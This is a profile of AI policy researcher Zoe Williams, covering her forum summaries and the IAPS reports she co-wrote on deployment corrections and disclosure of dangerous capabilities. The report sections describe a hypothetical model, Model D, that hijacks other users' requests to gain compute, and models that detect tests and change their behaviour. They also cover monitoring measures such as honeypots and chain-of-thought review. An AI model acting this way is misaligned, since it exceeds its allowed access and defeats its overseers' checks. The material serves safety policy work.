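# Zoe Williams: from Rethink Priorities and the forum summaries to AI policy research

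## Who is Zoe Williams, and how did she come to work on AI policy?

Zoe Williams is a New Zealander who manages and co-writes research on AI policy (she is not the *Guardian* columnist of the same name). In the second half of 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an AI policy think tank, named her its Managing Director. In 2022 and 2023, she became known in the effective altruism community for weekly summaries of posts on two online forums.

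Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. The EA Forum is its main online discussion site. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, where much of the discussion of AI alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend) takes place.

Williams came to AI policy through Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation that works on animal welfare, global health, AI and other causes. Its co-founders, Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford, ran it as co-CEOs from 2018, and by its own account it grew under them from two people to more than 60 staff. Wildeford also co-founded IAPS, which has a much narrower focus. *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes the institute's work, at the intersection of AI policy and national security, as research on preparedness, information and supply chain security,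 and international coordination, along with training for people who want to work in the field.

### Before 2022

Williams holds a BSc in Statistics and Psychology from the University of Canterbury, according to FAS's *Zoe Williams*, a short profile on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation. She then managed analytics and product teams in the tech industry. The profile and IAPS's *Zoe Williams*, her official biography, both highlight two projects. In one, she led research and development in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, with 13 teams on four continents. In the other, she modernised the analytics practice of New Zealand's largest online marketplace.

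Neither organisation names her employers, gives years for the jobs or explains what the language project was meant to produce. The only indication of how long this part of her career lasted is in her EA Forum profile, *Zoe Williams*, which lists 6 to 15 years of working experience. That range may include her later jobs.

When Rethink Priorities (2022) introduced that year's new staff, it wrote that Williams had been involved in effective altruism since 2014 and ran a local group in Christchurch. She was early by New Zealand standards, since Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Effective Altruism in Aotearoa New Zealand* dates the national community's activity from 2015. The staff notice does not give the year she took on the group.

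### Two jobs at Rethink Priorities

RP was growing fast when Williams arrived. It expected to hire 32 people in 2022 and to end the year with 58 permanent staff. The new posts included an Executive Research Assistant for each co-CEO. Laura Duffy assisted Davis, and Williams, who had started by August 2022, assisted Wildeford. The forum summaries date from her time in this post, and RP supported them.

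Rethink Priorities described Williams's background at the time as analytics, people management and project management, and listed her with the leadership staff. It didn't mention AI or the language project. The AI governance and strategy team separately recruited four people that year. (AI governance is the study of the laws, standards and institutions that could shape how people build and use AI.) Ashwin Acharya had studied the international distribution of AI research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Shaun Ee had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government. Amanda El-Dakhakhni had worked in the US Senate and the White House and advised technology companies, and Erich Grunewald had been a programmer at a hedge fund.

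Williams joined that side of the organisation the following spring. On 17 May 2023 she announced that she had recently become an AI Governance and Strategy Research Manager at RP, and that the summaries would pause as a result. Her exact start date is unclear, but she had been an assistant for no more than about a year. The management role fits her earlier experience running technical teams, though she had no publicly known background in policy work.

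### The move to IAPS

By the autumn her affiliation had changed. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report on how developers could limit or withdraw an AI model already in use, is dated 30 September 2023 and lists all three at IAPS. Williams appears as Research Manager, much the same title as in May. Ee, whom RP had recruited the year before, had also moved to IAPS. Judging by the names and titles, the most likely explanation is that RP's AI governance team, or a good part of it, became IAPS, and that Williams kept her job under the new name.

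When Williams moved from RP to IAPS, she probably stayed within one legal organisation, under the same board. RP is IAPS's fiscal sponsor, which means that it gives the institute a legal home so that IAPS does not have to set up its own charity. According to IAPS's *Governance*, RP, a California-based charity, runs the institute's operations through its own operations department, and IAPS answers to RP's board of directors.

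IAPS has its own leadership, publications and funding rules. It relies on philanthropic organisations and individual donors, and accepts no money from for-profit organisations, nor any funding that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. It also presents itself to the US government under its own name, calling itself a nonpartisan policy research nonprofit in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office. On Williams's CV, "Rethink Priorities" and "IAPS" can therefore both be correct for the same stretch of work, particularly in 2023.

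### Acting Co-Director, team lead, Managing Director

Her next title, Acting Co-Director of IAPS, comes from the FAS profile, which is undated. FAS's website numbers its pages, and her profile's number falls between those of two pages from 2024. The lower-numbered page is *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, a call for proposals whose organisers planned to answer applicants by 10 April and begin work in mid-April. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), the higher-numbered page, proposes a national system of AI incident reports and was published on 25 June. If the numbers follow the order in which FAS created the pages, her profile dates from around spring 2024.

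Other evidence fits that date. The call led to a set of 15 memos, and FAS's *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) lists one on an early warning system for AI-powered threats. In June 2024, Williams and five others published an IAPS report on nearly the same subject, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024). (A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that serves both defence and serious harm.) FAS may well have set up profiles for IAPS staff because of the early warning memo. Still, an organisation can edit a profile long after creating it, so spring 2024 is a good guess for when the page was created but a weaker one for the date of the job title.

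Williams seems to have shared the post with Amanda El-Dakhakhni, since *Amanda El-Dakhakhni*, an older version of El-Dakhakhni's IAPS biography, gives her the same job title. El-Dakhakhni oversaw external affairs and the institute's work on compute governance, which concerns the chips and computing power behind advanced AI. FAS lists Williams's interests as developing evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), frameworks for risk and response, and international governance. These roles and interests would fit an arrangement in which one co-director covered hardware and the other covered models, though neither IAPS nor FAS describes one.

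At some point Williams also led IAPS's Frontier Security team. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and according to her official biography, the team's task was to build up knowledge of what those models can do and of policy approaches to them. The biography places this job before her present one but gives no years. FAS's profile of Jam Kraprayoon, a co-author of the June 2024 report, has a page number close to that of her profile and lists him on a "Policy & Standards team". The Frontier Security team may have come later, in late 2024 or 2025, or the two teams may have existed at the same time, but one colleague's job description is not enough to tell.

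Williams's promotion to Managing Director came with a wider change in leadership. IAPS announced in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director* that Marron, who had joined in October 2024 as Director of Policy and Engagement, would lead the institute. Wildeford went from Chief Advisory Executive to Chief Strategy Officer. El-Dakhakhni became Director, in charge of the compute policy team, and Renan Araujo became Director of Programs, responsible for talent, field-building and events. Williams was to oversee day-to-day operations.

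This announcement is also undated. It appears on the institute's website between an item on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, and the institute's review of 2025, so it almost certainly dates from the second half of that year.

The three people promoted when Marron was appointed were all on RP's list of new staff for 2022. El-Dakhakhni started as a senior research manager in AI governance, Araujo as a researcher on the team for longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and Williams as an assistant. Marron's career had been in government, at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director* credits Nolan, who joined the leadership later, with 14 years of national security work for the US government. The institute was recruiting its public-facing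 leaders from Washington, while people who had come up through RP ran much of its internal work.

According to her official biography, Williams oversees all three of IAPS's research teams, as well as planning and the execution of strategy. This is much broader than the daily operations mentioned in the announcement, so her job may have grown since then, or the announcement may have described it loosely. Copies of IAPS's pages from April 2026 still list her as Managing Director, but they are too old to confirm whether she holds the post in December 2026. The notice of Nolan's appointment does not mention her.

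| Role | Organisation | Earliest dated evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Research Assistant to Peter Wildeford | RP | 2022 | Rethink Priorities |
| AI Governance and Strategy Research Manager | RP | 17 May 2023 | Williams's own announcement |
| Research Manager | IAPS | 30 September 2023 | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Acting Co-Director | IAPS | None; probably spring 2024 (inferred from page numbers) | FAS |
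| Head of the Frontier Security team | IAPS | None; before she became Managing Director | IAPS |
| Managing Director | IAPS | None; July to December 2025 (inferred from the order of items on the site) | IAPS |

### Why AI?

Williams's later biographies at IAPS and FAS omit the first two rows of that table. Both go straight from the tech industry to IAPS without mentioning RP, her job as an assistant or the forum summaries, which hides how she moved from the tech industry into AI policy. Short professional biographies always leave things out, and a think tank that addresses policymakers has an obvious reason to put a 13-team language project ahead of a year as an assistant.

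These biographies do not include her reasons for taking it, and her EA Forum profile has no biographical text. The comments shown there do not suggest a specialist in AI. They include summaries of posts on AI sentience, a funder's new bar for grants, and how to campaign against animal farming, as well as a long reply on plant-based and cell-based meat in which she notes that she has no background in animal welfare research.

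When she told her readers about the new job in May 2023, she thanked them, the narrator of the audio version and the writers whose posts she had summarised, but gave no reason for the change. Several things could have drawn her to AI policy. She had worked for Wildeford, who later gave up the joint leadership of Rethink Priorities (RP) to concentrate on AI. She had spent about eight months reading the most popular posts on two forums, one of which is largely about AI, and RP had an AI governance team that was hiring. Her interest could also have gone back to her work on language technology.

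## What were the weekly forum summaries, and how did she make them?

Williams summarised Peter Wildeford's weekly reading for him while working as his assistant, and on 30 August 2022 she began publishing the summaries on the EA Forum and LessWrong. She wrote that so much was being posted on the two forums that it had become hard to keep up. Her summaries reduced each popular post to a few sentences or bullet points, so that people could get the gist or decide whether to read the whole post.

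### The first issue

Williams explained her method at the top of the first issue. She searched each forum for posts from the past week with more than 40 karma (a score based on readers' votes), read or skimmed each one, and summarised those that seemed relevant to Wildeford. She listed the rest by title under "Didn't Summarize" and asked their authors not to take this as a judgement on quality. Most were probably less relevant to Wildeford's work, and some had titles that already summarised them. Posts that became popular after her Sunday cut-off could go into the next issue.

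She also skimmed five Twitter lists, on AI, effective altruism, forecasting, national security and science. She picked out short news items from them, such as the public launch of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the UK government's £800 million commitment to a new research funding body.

She left out technical AI posts because, she wrote, she didn't have the background knowledge "to do them justice". She soon relaxed this rule and was summarising alignment research well before she took a job in AI governance. In September she summarised a survey of 300 works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. She also covered a failed attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a system that would never complete a sentence with violent content. Later, she wrote up a post on inner misalignment, where a model ends up with different aims from the ones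 its developers asked for.

Williams was open about her shortcuts. She prefaced her summary of a health economist's critique of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a warning that she had only skimmed the article and might have missed parts. She described a list of researchers' opinions on automating alignment research as "summarized views of summarized views". She also wrote that it was "totally possible I'll get stuff wrong" because she had so many posts to get through, and asked authors to send corrections by comment or private message.

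### How the series changed

One reader of the first issue asked for the author's name beside each summary, to save a click, and Williams promised to add names the following week. Another complained that the entry on a set of animal welfare grants didn't mention what the grants were. Williams replied that she had decided partway through not to summarise that post, then forgotten to move it to the other list.

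Someone else suggested a podcast read by a human. Williams had no time to make one but invited anyone interested to take it on, and within weeks Coleman Snell was producing it. She announced the podcast in a September issue, which also opened with a short selection of top posts for people who didn't have time for all the summaries.

The podcast left out the LessWrong posts. Williams told a listener that they wanted to limit episodes to about 20 minutes so people could keep up each week. The LessWrong posts also tended to be more technical, and so harder to follow without the text. She thought they might do something for those posts later, but wasn't sure.

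Around December 2022, Williams began posting her summaries as comments under the original posts and inviting edits. In some comments she added that the summary would appear in that week's issue, so authors could correct it before it went out to subscribers. At least one author suggested a change, and Williams replied that she had edited the summary to reflect it. This was an improvement on the first issue, when authors couldn't see her summaries of their work until it was published.

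She reorganised the series in *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)* (2023). Each forum had previously had its own section, but writers were increasingly posting the same piece on both, so she merged the sections and sorted everything by topic. She also raised the minimum karma, since popular posts were getting higher scores than before, and added "special mentions" for a few posts below the minimum that she thought readers had undervalued. The first was an overview of methods for detecting new pathogens. She could set the minimum much higher when she had more to catch up on, as in a two-week issue written after a holiday, when she set it at 130.

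The January issue covers at least 30 posts, and the forum lists its reading time as 13 minutes, or less than half a minute per post. When authors had written their own short summaries, Williams sometimes just quoted those.

In March 2023 she published a compilation on LessWrong called "AI Safety - 7 months of discussion in 17 minutes". It earned 25 points there, more than any of the weekly issues she posted that spring. The following month she renamed the series without explaining the new title, dropping the forums' initials and the word "weekly". The first issue under the new name, "Summaries of top forum posts (27th March to 16th April)", covered three weeks because she had been travelling and on leave.

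### How many issues, and how many readers?

There were 30 issues. EA Forum's *Weekly Summaries (project)* (2022), an index page for the series, lists 29 and omits the one for 31 October to 6 November 2022, which appears among Williams's posts on LessWrong. Five issues covered two or three weeks, so the series has no real gaps between 21 August 2022 and 7 May 2023. The forum's estimated reading times range from 6 to 20 minutes and average about 13.

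The first issue received 144 points and 14 comments on the EA Forum. The 28 later issues on the index page received between 14 and 44 points, with a median of about 25, and 18 of them got no comments. Scores on LessWrong were mostly lower. For example, the issue for 20 to 26 March 2023 received 30 points on the EA Forum and 4 on LessWrong.

This may not reflect a steep loss of interest, since people vote for a new idea when it first appears and have little reason to vote again every week for something they already expect. The notice that the series was stopping got 51 points, more than any issue since the first, so a fair number of people evidently still cared about it. Those who read the summaries by email or listened to the podcast also had no need to visit the forum, so karma is better evidence of approval among people who vote than of the size of the audience.

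Neither Williams nor Rethink Priorities seems to have published subscriber or download figures for the weekly summaries. In May 2023 Williams thanked readers for completing a recent survey about the series and called their answers "great input", but the results don't appear to be public either.

### A sentence that went wrong

The first issue included a summary of a book-length report on climate change and longtermism, part of the research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The report's author expected less warming than people had once feared and put the chance of more than 4°C at 5%. He thought the greatest long-term danger was tipping points, where warming sets off feedback loops that cause more warming. He considered these unlikely to begin below 4°C, though he was very uncertain about how they work.

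Williams condensed his conclusion, writing that he considered climate change "one of the most important LT problems" (LT means longtermist) and mainly advised focusing on other risks because they were more neglected. A reader found this confusing and asked whether the sentence was missing a "not".

Williams reread the conclusion and found that she had slightly misunderstood the author's position, so the error wasn't a typo. In her corrected summary, climate change is still important, but less so than some other global catastrophic risks, such as biological ones, which are both more neglected and larger in scale. She explained on LessWrong that the mistake came from one sentence in the report, where the author called other risks more pressing to work on because they were so much more neglected. She had taken that as his whole argument and missed the point about scale.

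The difference matters to anyone deciding what to work on. If neglect were the only reason to prefer other risks, the case for them would weaken as more people began working on them, but if those risks are also larger, part of the case remains. For someone who read only the summary, the only clue to the mistake was that the sentence read oddly. Williams handled it well by checking the source, replacing the sentence and explaining what had misled her. But anyone who had already read the issue would probably have missed the correction.

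Condensing a post could also remove its author's caution. In April 2023 Williams summarised a post about a YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults on AI and human extinction. The post's author had run no statistical tests and warned that any comparison between groups was "eyeballed". Differences by region, gender and party did not seem meaningful, but younger people seemed more concerned. Williams wrote without qualification that there were no meaningful differences by region, gender or party, and did not mention age. In a follow-up poll, YouGov found that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over.

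### The pause and the GPT version

On 17 May 2023, Williams announced a pause in the summaries, planned to last about four to six months, while Rethink Priorities worked out what form they should take and hired someone to run them. She asked people to stay subscribed because the email list and podcast channel would be used again, and she recommended other newsletters and podcasts in the meantime.

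The series seems never to have resumed. The planned break was due to end between mid-September and mid-November 2023. The EA Forum's index page lists no later issue by Williams or a successor, and the pause notice is the last entry in her collection on LessWrong. There is no sign that Rethink Priorities hired a replacement, and no public explanation of why the plan lapsed.

Another forum user, Hamish McDoodles, tried to fill the gap with software. For *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary*, posted on 23 August 2023, he wrote scripts that collected every post from the past week with more than 50 karma, had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise each one, and assembled the results into a web page. He said using GPT-4 cost about $5, including his experiments.

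While she was still running the series, Williams said in a comment that she wrote all the summaries manually, but that she found ChatGPT's "pretty decent" and was looking into which types of posts it handled well.

The automated issue contained 32 summaries, 16 from each forum. It had no filter for relevance or difficulty, so it included a proof of a theorem in mathematical logic, the sort of technical material that Williams had at first avoided. Its makers thought the summaries were good enough to be useful but warned that they often left out valuable details or got the emphasis wrong. The summaries could also contain invented claims, though a minimal check had found none. Hamish had cut the middle out of posts that were too long for the model. Posts from the end of the week were at a disadvantage because they had had less time to gather votes. Williams had carried posts that became popular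 late over to the next issue, while the makers of the automated issue planned to wait a week before summarising anything.

Readers welcomed *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary*. One, who very much missed the weekly summaries, asked for it to become a newsletter like Williams's. The post got 59 points, more than any of her issues except the first, though like that issue it had the advantage of being new. Most complaints were about things she had got right by hand. The scripts credited some posts to the wrong username and dropped co-authors. Tobias Dänzer, who gave the most detailed feedback, found the tone a bit dry and wanted the posts grouped by topic, as Williams had done since January. He also suggested that the summaries say outright who would benefit from reading each post.

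The makers fixed some of the bylines and promised reading times, grouping by tags and disclaimers about accuracy. They agreed that the tone was boring and considered bullet points, or little poems to introduce the sections. They also mentioned a next issue, but the index page doesn't list one. The page missed one of Williams's issues, so a second issue of theirs may exist, but the project probably didn't last long.

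Automated summaries later appeared on the EA Forum. The forum's team runs an account called SummaryBot, which posts a short summary and a list of key points under individual posts. Williams did something similar when she left summaries as comments. SummaryBot helps people who have already found a post, whereas her weekly issues also helped them find posts to read.

### When she spoke for herself

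You can't learn much about Williams's own opinions from her summaries. She summarised one post arguing that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead to powerful enough AI, and in the January issue she covered another arguing that high confidence in doom is unjustified. She presented both as their authors' arguments and didn't take sides. Her judgement shows mainly in which posts she chose to include, especially as special mentions.

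Williams gave her own views in a few comments, two of them about how to ask people questions. In 2022, she pointed out that some questions in someone's survey asked whether a thing "will" happen and others whether it was "likely" or "plausible", which made the answers hard to compare. She thought "plausible" was particularly vague, because one person might take it to mean a chance of at least 1% and another only that the thing wasn't completely impossible.

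The other concerned a question in the YouGov survey. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on some AI development, then asked whether they supported such a pause, and 69% did. A reader of the post Williams had summarised, *New survey 46% of Americans are concerned about extinction*, objected that the question mentioned supporters of a pause but no opponents, which would push people towards saying yes.

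In reply, Williams pointed to the follow-up poll, in which YouGov split respondents into three groups. One group got no background, another heard the case for a pause, and the last heard both sides. Support was lowest in the group with no background, at 58%, which she called "still pretty high". The wording may explain much of the gap between 58% and 69%, but a majority favoured a pause even without the prompt.

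Her longest comment of this kind was about meat substitutes. Someone had asked about promoting plant-based meat alongside cell-based meat, which is grown from animal cells, and suggested the two might compete. Williams leaned towards having both. She wrote that they would take some customers from each other, but that both were also competing with the far larger market for conventional meat, and some people would eat one and not the other. Taste, cost and each product's cultural associations would matter. She was "really not sure" how to divide the effort between them. She suggested promoting plant-based meat more at first, because the technology was further along, and watching for when it stopped winning new customers, since the people it hadn't won over might need a different option.

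## What does the AI policy research she co-wrote propose?

Williams co-wrote two long reports about what should happen when someone discovers that an AI model can do something dangerous. *Deployment corrections*, from September 2023, covers what the developer should do if the model is already in use. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from June 2024, is mainly about whom to tell. The co-authors present their positions jointly and don't say who wrote which part, so outsiders can't tell which ideas were hers.

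### Dangers that appear after release

O'Brien and colleagues gave several reasons to expect developers' pre-release tests to miss some dangers. Testing methods were still at an early stage in 2023, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all. Some dangers arise only outside the laboratory, for instance when a model interacts with other systems. A deceptive model might also detect a test and behave well until it ended.

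A model can also become more dangerous after passing its tests. Users may find better ways of prompting it, connect it to outside tools or build it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. In one of the report's three invented cases, a company raises how many prompts customers can send per hour to a model that hasn't changed since the company tested it. The old limit had made home-made agents stall a few minutes into each hour. Once they can run without stopping, agents spread widely, and opposition forces use them to destabilise a small country's government.

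The authors therefore wanted developers to be able to restrict a released model quickly, and they described a range of ways to do it. The mildest affect only some users. A developer can block particular accounts, or keep a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. It can also cap the number of prompts, filter out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus, or stop customers from training the model further. It can ban high-stakes uses or cut off the model's access to the web. The most drastic options are to take the model off the market, disconnect the power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model.

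In the agents case, the company brings back the hourly limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and improving its tracking.

Milder options matter because shutting a model down can itself do a lot of damage. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many people depended on either. The authors worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it.

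None of this works if the developer has lost control of the model. Anyone who has a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their proposal for this reason, and suggested looking for other ways to get the benefits of openness. This leaves a big gap, because highly capable Chinese models dominated open source by the end of 2025, according to IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025). An appendix to the 2023 report describes a partial remedy. Because most large deployments run on rented cloud servers, the companies that own the servers could help to trace a harmful model and shut it down.

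### The four stages in one example

O'Brien and colleagues divided the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They adapted these from US government guidance on computer security incidents.

A hypothetical general-purpose model called Model D has been public for a week and has internet access. A user asks it to develop a universal antiviral, and it concludes that it needs more computing power. It hacks into the requests that customers are sending to other copies of the model, replaces them with pieces of its own problem, and reads the answers.

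The company has to prepare well before this by working out what could go wrong, what will trigger a response and who can order one. Some responses have to be automatic, because software can fail faster than people can meet. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For other decisions, Williams and her co-authors suggested that several people might each have the authority to stop a model, just as any worker could halt Toyota's production line. Customers who can't do without the service need a fallback, such as an older model or human operators.

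Monitoring begins to detect the problem in the early hours. Between 1am and 2am, about 15% of requests get answers unrelated to the question, rising to about 30% over the next hour. Customers mark answers as unsatisfactory, and some larger clients contact the security team. When the share of unsatisfactory answers passes 3%, the system automatically suspends access for all but a small set of essential users.

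In this example, when the alarm goes off depends heavily on how the company defines its trigger. Only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could complain, since software handles the rest. If the company counts complaints as a share of all answers, the rate would be at most 1.5% in the first hour, and would reach 3% only when nearly a third of the answers were wrong. If it counts them as a share of the answers that people see, the alarm could go off almost at once. The authors don't specify which they mean, but they do warn that an oversensitive alarm can go off so often that staff stop taking it seriously.

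In the execution stage, the security team studies the strange requests and finds that they all concern biology. A few customers confirm they never sent them. By 5am the team concludes there has been a hack. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader consults the company's playbook and shuts the model down without waiting for them. The team also alerts its contacts in government and at the companies that supply the computing power.

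During recovery, the team discovers that the hacker was Model D itself. The company keeps it offline, cancels plans to train it further and won't bring back an earlier model until it knows whether that one could do the same. It also presses other developers to accept two limits until someone has designed a test for this behaviour. They would keep existing models off the internet if training them took more than 70% of the computing power used to train Model D, and would release no new models above that threshold.

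This last step is the hardest to believe, because Model D's competitors would have to hold back their own products over something that happened at another company.

### Why a company might not act

O'Brien and colleagues knew that companies would have reasons to leave a dangerous model running. Pulling it costs them revenue and breaks their customers' products, and some of those customers may switch to a competitor for good. A company that hasn't reserved the right to restrict its model could also face legal trouble. They recommended that companies reserve that right in contracts, offer customers a substitute and compensate them. These ordinary business remedies would probably be enough for a short outage.

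Competition is a harder problem, because a cautious company bears the cost of withdrawing its model and loses customers to a less cautious one, and open models may soon reach the same capability anyway. Williams and her co-authors suggested that developers agree on a common response through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and through the voluntary commitments leading companies made to the White House in 2023. They thought an international agreement might be necessary too. In a footnote, they raised the idea of a mutual insurance pool, like those in shipping, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to pull a model.

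No I-owe-you arrangement of this kind had been put into practice. The authors called their ideas tentative and wrote that the challenges would "require significant work to solve".

### Who should hear about it first?

The 2024 report covers an earlier stage, when someone has found a dangerous capability but the public doesn't yet know about it. O'Brien and five colleagues developed their plan through interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They based it loosely on how the software industry handles security flaws. A researcher who finds one reports it privately, so that the software's maker can fix it before attackers hear about it.

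Under the plan, an employee of the developer, a hired evaluator, a government scientist or an independent researcher who finds the capability would report it to a clearinghouse, preferably an office in the US government. The clearinghouse would judge how serious the report was and pass it to a working group for that type of danger. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, might lead the group on hacking, and the Department of Energy the group on nuclear weapons. Some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself and spread, don't clearly belong to any agency, so the clearinghouse might have to track those itself. The most severe threats would go to the President and the National Security Council.

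Williams and her co-authors expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. They estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year. To sort the reports, they recommended adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws, which assigns each flaw a course of action such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". They preferred this to a common method of scoring flaws from 1 to 10, because a score doesn't always help people decide what to do.

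They illustrated the value of early warning with another invented case. Partway through training, a model proves able to find and exploit security flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the clearinghouse, CISA confirms the result, and government agencies use the model to find and patch the flaws. When a hostile country attacks with a similar model a year later, there is little left to exploit.

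This works only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. That time is limited because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Unlike a software flaw, a capability can't be removed from the world with a patch.

Hacking is also a favourable example, since defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws. In the report's other, less comforting case, a biological design tool gets better at producing viable viruses, and many more people could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Defenders can restrict access to the tool, improve the screening of DNA orders and start work on vaccines, but they would have little time to do all of this.

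The plan depends on tests that can find dangerous capabilities. Williams and her co-authors assumed that such tests existed and would improve, although several of their interviewees thought the existing ones were inadequate.

### Leaks, incentives and legal authority

Companies told to hand over their test results would worry about leaks, so Williams and her co-authors proposed exempting trade secrets from freedom of information requests and not collecting details of a model's architecture, training data or training techniques. The reports would still be quite revealing. They would include the chips and computing power behind a model, where those chips are and how the company plans to respond to an incident. An office that held this information for every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies, so they also proposed very strong security and giving each recipient only the information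 it needed.

Finders had other reasons to keep quiet. They might break the law by getting a model to reveal nuclear secrets, or by making an illegal substance to check that a model's recipe worked. Many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection. Developers were unsure whether comparing results with each other violated antitrust law. Williams and her co-authors wanted Congress to require developers to report, and to protect the people and companies that did. They pointed to a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats as a template.

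President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already required some reporting. It relied on a power in the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Williams and her co-authors thought this power might not hold up as the basis for a complex and permanent system, which was another reason to want a new law.

Three of the six, not including Williams, published a shorter version of the plan, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024). They warned that the next administration might overturn the order's reporting rules and suggested that, in that case, the government could sign voluntary agreements with companies. They also chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, to host the clearinghouse. The longer report had listed it as one of four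 candidates.

Kraprayoon and colleagues responded to the objection that compulsory reporting would burden business by noting that it would affect only a few large companies. They told those who wanted the government to collect reports of actual incidents instead that both kinds of report were useful, but that a warning about a capability could prevent an incident.

### What has happened since

The warning about the next administration proved correct. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and Congress has not set up the proposed system.

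The closest US law to the proposal is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers. However, it mainly covers things that have already gone wrong, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability during testing won't necessarily have to report it. The law also doesn't create the working groups that would act on a warning.

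SB 53 is somewhat closer to the 2023 report. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and largely lets them choose the response. O'Brien and colleagues had similarly recommended that developers prepare response plans. The resemblance doesn't show that the report influenced the law, since other industries had used such plans for years.

IAPS has since proposed a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally before release. The standard would work across SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. IAPS has also studied how to share warnings across borders, which the 2024 paper left for later research. After the United States and China agreed to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, IAPS recommended a standard written template and gave examples of when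 to use it.

The technology has changed more than the law. In June 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues were not immediately concerned that existing models could meaningfully help people threaten national security. They proposed starting with a small "fire alarm" system and expanding it once there was stronger evidence. In 2026, IAPS described Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a national security risk that required urgent action, so by the memo's standard it is time to expand the system.

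Model D also looks less far-fetched now. IAPS describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as the first known case of an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions to pick a target and carry out an attack from start to finish.

### Other reports

Two weeks after *Deployment corrections*, Williams was one of six authors of *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), this time as Deputy Director. They argued that developers need several layers of protection, and described three ways to look for gaps, based on the safety tasks an organisation must perform, the stages of a model's development, and the methods attackers use. When they applied the first two to the voluntary commitments of July 2023, they found gaps in areas such as monitoring after release.

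In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (September 2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by category. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, and none dealt specifically with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Williams and her co-authors expected companies to have little incentive to fill that gap. They could count only published research, so the companies may have done more in private. The title page lists Williams as Acting Co-Director.

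Williams may also have worked on *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 IAPS guide to overseeing AI agents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites it under Jam Kraprayoon's name alone, but citations sometimes leave out co-authors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) included the guide among reputable guidance for organisations in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which they wrote for an Australian government department.

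### The Frontier Security team

IAPS's Frontier Security team, which Williams used to lead, has published mostly on cybersecurity and tracking what advanced models do. IAPS's summaries of this work don't name her or any other author, so the credit belongs to the team.

In 2025 IAPS introduced "differential access", the idea of controlling who can use AI with strong hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The team then advised on how the government could support it. Another IAPS report found that the US government had too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no way to bring in outside experts fast enough.

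In 2026 the team proposed federal pilot projects that would use AI to test the defences of hospitals and public utilities. It also suggested using honeypots, decoys that an AI agent has no legitimate reason to touch, to catch agents that misbehave inside an organisation. It set out the contract terms that independent evaluators would need to work credibly inside AI companies. It also argued that companies automating their research should direct an effective share of it towards security.

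Several of the team's publications concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and the team wants them to report regularly on whether it remains reliable. One reason is that, according to the team, models can now detect when someone is testing them and strategically change their answers, as O'Brien and colleagues feared in 2023. The team recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, standardising evaluators' access to models and strengthening the safeguards that apply after release.
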